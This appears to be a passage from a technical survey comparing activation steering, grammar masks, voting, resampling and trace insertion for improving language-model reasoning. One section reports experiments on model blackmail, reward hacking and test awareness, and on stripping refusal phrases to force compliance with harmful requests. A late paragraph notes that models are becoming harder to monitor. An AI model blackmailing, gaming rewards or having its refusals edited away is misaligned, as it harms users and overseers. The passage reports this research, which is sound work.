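In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects in text that was still fluent. They defined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and thoroughness, and built difference-of-means vectors for them in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then steered each behaviour that responded reliably, using only strengths that did not make the text degenerate. Another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

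Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects came from the particular vectors, not from disturbance in general.

Steering tended to make responses more elaborate or more terse, with behaviours such as initiative and depth of explanation rising or falling together. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Vectors that shorten reasoning traces may therefore also make a model explain less in its answers, although Ong and colleagues did not test those vectors.

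Comparing steering vectors beforehand does little to predict side effects. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because similarity is symmetric and side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Liu's proposal to measure overlap before steering relies on a similar geometric comparison, so it could miss many side effects.

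Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a steering vector changes as it passes through later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. Their method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68–78% of cases.

Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning seem less sensitive to steering. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for aims including reducing hallucination and demographic bias. Scores on multiple-choice science and reasoning questions changed by less than 2 points on average, but social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, worsened by up to 76%. Steering for one purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards, so safety tests need repeating after any vector is added.

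Siu and colleagues limited side effects by rejecting any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Adding a gate, which applied steering only when the prompt resembled the target cases, also reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. For demographic bias, the gate triggered steering on many prompts that did not need it, much like the gate that Cho and Kweon found firing on 98% of tokens.

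None of the vectors in *SteeringSafety* was meant to improve reasoning, and the benchmark doesn't test instruction following. Instruction following matters for long reasoning traces because a steered model could solve a problem but ignore the requested units or answer format. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which steering modestly lowered performance on unrelated tasks.

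### The same vector can help one input and harm another

Average results can hide many cases where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets of two-option questions about behaviours such as flattery and willingness to accept correction. For each question, they measured how the gap between the logits of the two answers changed as they increased the steering strength. In several datasets, the gap moved the wrong way for almost half of the questions.

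Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when building the vectors. The vectors usually still worked when the system prompt or user prompt changed, but less well on average.

Braun and colleagues found similar results on 36 such datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering shifted the logits the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The average effect can still be clearly positive at that rate. For example, if the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation 2.3 times the average, a third of them will be negative. A shift in the logits does not always change the answer, so fewer than a third of the answers would have become worse.

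Two measurements can help predict which steering vectors will be reliable. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

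For reasoning errors, agreement between the differences is useful but insufficient. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the differences (3, −2) and (3, 2) each have a high cosine similarity, 0.83, with their average of (3, 0), but the average corrects neither answer. The shared part marks the error without causing it, and measuring agreement can't show whether a shared part is a marker or a cause.

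### A vector may stop working in a reasoning model

Liu and Sreedhar's experiments on cognitive biases show how much related models can differ. They wrote 470 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, or lure, suggested by a known bias. They then steered the models along a probe direction on the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of answers that matched the lure rose steadily from 31% at a steering strength of +5 to 69% at −5. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture, no tested layer gave a steady trend, and the share varied by at most 5 percentage points. As with errors in reasoning, a probe could read the distinction from the distilled model's activations, but steering did not reliably control it.

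Reasoning models can still be steered, as SEAL and CREST changed the habits of several distilled models, including Qwen-based ones from the same family as this model. Liu and Sreedhar used a vector of fixed length, which may have been small compared with the distilled model's activations, and they note that calibrated or changing interventions might work. A reasoning model also writes a long trace before answering, which gives it more chances to recover from a push towards the lure.

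Some reasoning models also make fewer errors that need correcting. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 Instruct model fell for 19.6% of the lures, compared with 0.4% for the version trained to think. A steering vector against these biases could improve the thinking version very little and could still have side effects.

### Some models recover from steering by starting again

A large model sometimes undoes the effect of steering partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

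In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the new answer contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved this way in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 responses.

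To find features involved in the recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activations on matched and mismatched question-answer pairs and selected 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. If the responses are independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not have this effect. Most recoveries still happened without the 26 features, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

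The model seems to restart mainly in response to the off-topic text. When the same model was given the off-topic openings without steering, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts led to an improvement. Steering made the model less likely to restart (2–3% of cases) and less likely to improve when it did (about 50%).

After restarting, the model stayed on topic better than the presence of on-topic text alone would explain. The researchers continued responses under steering from three starting points and scored the relevance of what followed. The score was 54.5 after the model's own restart, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage, and 8.7 with no earlier text. The wording of the correction might be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or restarting might activate other internal mechanisms.

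This suggests that steering could sometimes make stronger models write extra text that counteracts it. Tsui found that models trained to reason at length correct their own text more readily, and they might restart more often if a steering vector makes their output visibly odd. Prompts also affect how often models recover. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%.

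The evidence for a general trend with model size is weak, because only one model showed the effect at a substantial rate and it differed from the others in more than size. Its recoveries also occurred in a narrow range of steering strengths. With stronger steering, its output became repetitive and it recovered less often. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering that helps with the task, which would give the model no off-topic text to react to.

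### Steering is cheap to compute but awkward to serve

Adding a vector to one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model performs about 8 billion multiplications. With K heads, k error directions and head outputs of length d, the checks in MAGS take about K × k × d multiplications per token. For three heads, ten directions and outputs of 128 numbers, that is 3,840. Correcting every head would double that, bringing the total to about a millionth of the model's own work.

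In practice, steering slows a model mostly because the model has to be interrupted to make the change. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured this delay in *EasySteer*, using a steering tool built on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They used vectors of zeros so that steering would not alter the text or its length. The table gives the loss in tokens per second for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

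| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Steering 28 layers added much less than 28 times the delay of steering one, which suggests that a large part of the delay doesn't depend on the number of layers steered. The relative slowdown would probably be smaller in a larger model, because each token takes longer to compute anyway.

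Steering can also reduce total generation time. If a vector shortens traces by 25% and reduces throughput by 12.3%, the total time falls by about 14%.

The choice of software affects speed more than the steering method does. On long outputs with many requests, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second with all layers steered, while two research tools, pyreft and repeng, produced 653 and 317. Delays measured with such research tools are therefore a poor guide to delays in a well-built service.

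Standard vLLM does not give users access to activations, according to *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026), which presents a plug-in that does. Part of the difficulty is that vLLM processes tokens from many users' requests together. *vLLM Lens*, which describes another plug-in, explains that the software has to track which tokens belong to which request and steer only the intended ones. Triggered steering complicates this further because requests in the same batch will need corrections at different times.

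### Rewinding costs the tokens it throws away

How much rewinding slows generation depends on how far back the decoder goes and how often. FASB rewinds at most once per answer and deletes ten tokens when it does, which adds about 3% to the number of tokens generated for a 300-token solution. The decoder can reuse the stored results for the text before the cut, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again.

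Repeated rewinding takes more computation. If a new continuation avoids the error with probability p, and the detector judges every attempt correctly, the decoder needs 1/p tries on average. For a 50-token stretch with p = 0.25, it generates an average of 200 tokens instead of 50. A late alarm can waste far more, because returning to the start after 6,000 tokens discards all of them. False alarms use as much computation as real ones and bring no benefit.

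### The cost of a mask depends on the grammar

The simplest way to compute a mask is to check every token in the vocabulary with the parser at every step. This is slow, since Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3's has about 262,000. *XGrammar* (2024) reduces the delay by computing the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. The two need to synchronize only just before the next token is sampled.

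XGrammar also works out most of the mask in advance. In each parser state, many tokens are always allowed or always forbidden, so XGrammar stores those results. Whether other tokens are valid depends on the earlier text. For example, a token made of two closing brackets is valid only if at least two brackets are open. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *XGrammar-2* to agents that switch between many tools, each with its own format. They reuse stored results between formats and report almost no added delay. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang both include XGrammar, so masks are much easier to deploy than steering.

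Complex grammars leave more tokens to check while the model is writing. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removes these checks by working out beforehand which parser states accept each token. The decoder then examines the parser's state once and looks up the complete mask of allowed tokens. This made computing masks up to 700 times faster for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. The preparation can take a long time for a complex grammar, so it is worthwhile only if many requests use the same grammar.

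Typical speeds can be misleading because some masks take much longer to compute than others. In tests on database queries in *GRID* (2026), llguidance, a leading program, took 6.6 microseconds at the median but 384 at the 90th percentile. The paper's own method took 3.6 microseconds at the median and 80 at the 90th percentile. Even 384 microseconds is short compared with the roughly 15 milliseconds that the unsteered model took per token in the EasySteer test. But if a server handles 32 requests together and has to wait for the slowest mask, at least one mask will exceed the 90th-percentile time in 97% of steps, assuming the delays are independent.

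That may help explain why *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) found a larger slowdown than "almost none". In the paper's Qwen tests, XGrammar alone reduced throughput by 10.3–15.4% with 32 requests at a time. The paper's own stricter constraints for program code reduced throughput by a further 10.6–17.8%.

Constraints on reasoning can slow generation even more, because a theorem prover may have to search for every valid inference. In the pigeonhole proofs, four pigeons were enough to make the list of legal steps too long to handle. Checking completed steps instead of single tokens keeps the delay manageable. For a model that takes 15 milliseconds per token, a 50-millisecond check at every token would make generation take more than four times as long, but the same check once every 30 tokens would add only about 11% to the time.

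## When are they worth using instead of voting, resampling or editing the text?

Steering is worth using mainly when someone controls the model's weights and generating several samples per problem is impractical. A constraint is worth using when a program can check the rule that matters. In most other cases, generating more text is safer. Majority voting often brings larger gains than steering but uses several times the compute. A method that resamples only suspicious steps has matched an eight-sample vote while generating 21–40% more tokens than a single solution.

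### What each method needs

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples N complete solutions and returns the most common final answer:

answer = the y that maximises Σ 1[y(i) = y]

Here 1[y(i) = y] is 1 if solution i ends in the answer y and 0 otherwise. Voting doesn't require a way to recognise a right answer, but a program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

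Regenerating a flawed passage means rewinding and generating it again without steering. This requires a detector or a check to decide when to rewind. In code generation, the check can be a test run after each statement. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) uses such tests to decide whether to rewind, and the model's uncertainty to help decide how far.

The third alternative is to insert text into the reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a general way to control reasoning models. The text can be a general instruction, such as the request to review the latest steps that the method in *Reflective Confidence* (2025) inserts when the model's confidence drops. It can also be a specific correction, such as "a week has 7 days" in the earlier problem about 52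 cows, but then someone has to know the right fact.

| Method | Information needed | Access needed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over N solutions | Answers that a program can compare | Text output | N − 1 more solutions |
| Regenerating a passage | A detector or a check | Continuing from partial text | Every discarded passage |
| Inserting text | The text and a place for it | Continuing from edited text | The insertion and the model's response to it |
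| Steering | Usually labelled traces | Activations | None directly |
| Constrained decoding | A rule | Next-token probabilities | None directly |

### Voting needs wrong answers that disagree

Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time. If no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the right answer. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it is wrong, that answer appears 60% of the time, and a vote over 11 samples is right only 25% of the time.

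Voting over 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to an early result cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Voting over very few samples is less reliable. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions by 2.5 points.

Voting may also help less with models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that such training makes a model wrong less often but concentrates its remaining errors on fewer wrong answers. The study did not establish that this reduces the benefit of voting (p = 0.10). None of the seven methods it tested for weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a plain vote. This fits the earlier finding that choosing answers with an error probe did worse than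 majority voting.

### Resampling only the suspicious steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge each step before adding it to the trace. Their method, Self-Step Rejection (SSR), uses a small LoRA adapter that is active only during judging. If the adapter gives a step a low score, the decoder deletes it and samples another from the same point. SSR allows up to 8 attempts at each step and 12 rejections per solution.

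To label steps for training, the researchers sampled continuations and estimated the chance V of reaching the right answer. They rejected the first step t at which

V(t) ≤ (1 − τ) × V(0)

where V(0) is the chance at the start and τ is the tolerated loss. They left later steps unlabelled, because those might only inherit the damage. Comparing each step with the previous one would have been impractical. In one trace, the average change per step was about 5 percentage points, and detecting a change that small would take about 1,600 continuations at each point.

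They tested SSR on 293 competition problems. The table converts their percentages into problems solved and gives token counts relative to a single solution.

| Model | One solution | Vote over 8 | SSR | Tokens, vote | Tokens, SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 156 | 184 | 190 | 8.1× | 1.2× |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67 | 84 | 84 | 8.1× | 1.4× |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 161 | 199 | 191 | 7.3× | 1.3× |

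Across the three models, voting solved 467 problems and SSR solved 465 with about a sixth of the tokens. The token counts exclude the compute needed to train the adapter and to have the model read and judge each step. Voting can also use fewer tokens. A version that stops sampling early used 4.5 to 6.2 times the tokens of one solution, with similar accuracy.

Using the adapter to pick which steps to reject seems to matter more than the resampling itself. Qwen3-14B averaged 54.5% across the five tests both without resampling and with steps rejected at random, compared with 64.6% with SSR. The random control may be weaker than it looks, because its scores on the two sets of 100 problems are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that it covered only 30 problems from each.

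SSR also avoids a weakness of many error probes, which is that they partly detect hard problems instead of bad steps. Xiong and colleagues trained the adapter to compare steps that follow the same text, so the problem's difficulty can't explain why it rates one step above another. Removing that part of the training lowered the average score from 64.6% to 58.5%.

The point the decoder restarts from also matters when a trace contains several solutions. In *FoE* (2026), restarting inside the first solution led to a wrong answer less than 1% of the time, while restarting inside a later one failed much more often.

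### Steering against voting

Dong and colleagues compared AdaRAS, their gated steering method, with a vote over four samples. AdaRAS solved three more AIME 2024 problems and one more AIME 2025 problem than the vote did. These differences are too small to show that AdaRAS is more accurate, and a vote over only four samples is a weak baseline. AdaRAS added only about 0.1 seconds per problem.

Steering and sampling can work together. When Dong and colleagues counted a programming task as solved if any of four attempts passed, AdaRAS raised the total from 140 to 144 of 149 tasks.

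*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports a larger advantage over voting. Its method compares the activations of consecutive tokens at layer 16. If the two point in nearly opposite directions and a rough prediction from that layer is uncertain, the decoder deletes one token and regenerates it with steering. The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | No steering | Vote over 16 | Steering and rewinding |
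|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 88.1 | 81.6 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

On MATH-500, the method used 752 tokens per problem, compared with 4,070 for the vote. However, steering may not explain the whole gain. The method's answers used about 500 more tokens than ordinary ones, and rewinding cannot account for the difference, because the decoder went back one token an average of only 1.61 times per problem. The ordinary answers averaged about 255 tokens, close to the common limit of 256. If many of them were cut off at such a limit, much of the gain could come from the method's answers having room to finish.

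The trigger also did a poor job of telling wrong traces from right ones, flagging 27% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones. Moving the method to layer 14, where the signal was stronger, reduced accuracy to 29.2%, almost the same as with no steering. Gupta and Kumar suggest that the best layer for detecting an error may not be the best layer for correcting it. But such a large drop from moving two layers also makes the main result look fragile.

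### A small cheap gain against a large expensive one

In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), voting over 12 traces used 6,782 tokens per question, or about 565 per trace. Suppose a model with traces of that length solves 600 of 1,000 problems. If steering adds 3 percentage points and a 12-sample vote adds 10, the model solves 30 more problems with steering, which takes almost no extra computation, or 100 more with voting, which takes about 12 times as many tokens.

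| | One solution | Steering | Vote over 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 600 | 630 | 700 |
| Tokens generated | 0.57 million | 0.57 million | 6.8 million |

The vote solves 70 more problems than steering but generates about 6.2 million more tokens, or about 89,000 for each additional right answer. At $10 per million tokens, that is 89 cents per additional right answer. The vote is the better choice if a wrong answer would waste an hour of an engineer's time, but steering is better for sorting millions of messages, where a mistake costs a fraction of a cent.

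Steering also solves more problems when there are more than the available computers can handle. It takes 6.8 million tokens to attempt 12,000 problems with steering and solve 7,560 of them, or to attempt 1,000 with voting and solve 700.

Building the vector also uses tokens. Sampling eight attempts at each of 300 problems would take about 1.4 million, as many as the vote adds on about 220 problems. Choosing the layer and strength and confirming a small gain would add to that total.

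*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts corrected and spoiled answers separately, which is also useful when deciding whether to use steering or constrained decoding. A method that gains 30 problems could correct 30 answers and spoil none, or correct 130 and spoil 100. The second would be a poor choice for anyone who relies on the model's existing answers.

### Inserting a fact into the trace

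*Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested inserted text on questions that require several facts. One question asks who heads the government of the country that the Volvo 850 comes from. The researchers inserted the false statement that Volvo comes from Italy, which changed the required answer from Ulf Kristersson to Giorgia Meloni.

The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the new fact when it was placed in the prompt, in a prompt with worked examples, or in the reasoning trace. The last column compares reasoning length with and without insertion, using the prompt with examples as the baseline.

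| Model | In the prompt | Prompt with examples | In the trace | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.8 | 63.6 | 76.0 | −45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.1 | 78.4 | 84.7 | −64% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.5 | 82.5 | 83.9 | −57% |
| QwQ-32B | 72.7 | 81.0 | 79.5 | −58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.8 | 76.8 | 79.6 | −2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 | −26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 80.4 | 82.0 | −31% |
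| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5 | 79.1 | 77.7 | −25% |

On average, insertion beat the best prompt by about 7 points for the three distilled models but by only 0.3 points for the other five. The shorter traces are a clearer benefit, but the researchers edited traces after generating them, so the lengths may leave out some discarded text.

Insertion worked better near the start of the trace than near the end, and better when the wording resembled the model's own style. One insertion generally worked better than repeated ones. The researchers supplied the fact that determined the answer, so these results show that inserted text can redirect reasoning, but not that it can repair an unknown mistake.

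### When resampling fails and inserted text works

SSR worked in mathematics because steps sampled from the same point differed in how often they led to the right answer. If every sample leads to the same behaviour, the decoder cannot change the outcome by rejecting text.

Experiments on unwanted behaviour in reasoning models illustrate this. Researchers tried to change five behaviours, including blackmail, reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and a model's awareness that it is being tested. They compared three edits to the reasoning trace:

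- replacing a suspicious phrase with prepared text
- inserting the same prepared text at random positions
- deleting a suspicious phrase and resampling, up to ten times, until it no longer appeared

Random insertion generally worked best, replacement was competitive only for reward hacking, and resampling had little effect in any setting. The model tended to express the same intention in different words. Of 30 failed attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests by replacing phrases, 83% failed because the detector missed a phrase such as "I should decline".

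These results don't carry over directly to mathematics, because a reminder to act ethically can be useful anywhere in a trace, while a correction has to address the specific calculation. General reminders did little in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. One baseline, budget forcing, makes a model think longer, typically by adding "Wait" when it would otherwise stop. For Qwen3-14B, it doubled the number of tokens and lowered the average score from 54.5% to 53.6%. Tsui got much better results with "Wait" placed directly after a known error.

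### Steering against a prompt or a word ban

An instruction in the prompt can rival steering for shortening reasoning. *VERS* compares its steering vector with an instruction to solve concisely and avoid repetition. On GSM8K, steering Qwen3-1.7B saved 45.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while the prompt saved 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On 322 harder questions from the same test, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with the prompt and fell by 0.2 points with steering.

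*VERS* also has one of the few direct comparisons of steering with a token constraint. The table shows results for the same model on 400 MATH questions.

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| SEAL | 18.6% | −1.8 |
| Ban on doubt words, only where VERS steers | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| Ban on doubt words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
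| Stopping once a trial answer is confident | 37.6% | −2.9 |

Half-strength steering saved about as many tokens as the complete ban and lost less accuracy. The ban applied only at the steering points is a fairer comparison because both methods act at the same places. Steering saved more tokens than this ban, but the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

### What the rule and the available access permit

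A mask is the natural choice if a program can list every valid next token. If the program can check only finished steps, as a test suite does for code, regenerating the failed step makes more sense. A method can also apply explicit rules to the model's activations, as *ActivationReasoning* (2025) does, but as with a mask, someone has to write the rules first. The method's accuracy stayed above 95% on logic puzzles with up to five steps, while Llama-8B with ordinary step-by-step reasoning fell below 60%. *ActivationReasoning* used about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 11 million for a version that voted over four samples.

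Without such rules, steering is an option if the weights are open and there are enough paired right and wrong traces. These pairs can be scarce. Dong and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem and kept only problems with exactly four right answers, which left 15 of 60 AIME problems and 13 of 104 from another competition. They note that pairs are hard to obtain for models that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

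People who use a model through a commercial interface can't steer its activations unless the provider offers that option. They can still change the prompt, or sample several answers and take a vote. Some providers also let them enforce an output format. They can edit the reasoning trace or regenerate part of it only if the provider shows the trace and lets the model continue from altered text.

### Stronger models and reasoning that is never written

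Replacing the model can help far more than steering it. In tests by Gupta and Kumar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 44.0% of MATH-500 with steering and rewinding. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a newer model half the size, solved 90.0% without steering. The teams used different prompts and limits, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 46-point gap.

Most steering experiments on reasoning use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best closed models of late 2026. *VERS* tested a larger one, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that solved 83.4% of a set of competition problems. Steering cut its token use by 22.5% but lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points. The three smaller models tested lost between 3.2 and 7.0 points, so using a larger model did not reliably prevent the loss in accuracy.

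Stronger models may also leave less written reasoning to correct. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Text edits and token constraints can't correct a step the model never writes. Majority voting and constraints on the final answer still work, because neither needs written reasoning.

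Steering can in principle affect reasoning the model doesn't write out, since the model computes activations either way. But most steering vectors for reasoning come from written traces, and methods such as SEAL and *VERS* apply them at paragraph breaks. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning on final answers would not need a written trace, though Sinii and colleagues tested theirs on models that wrote out their reasoning.
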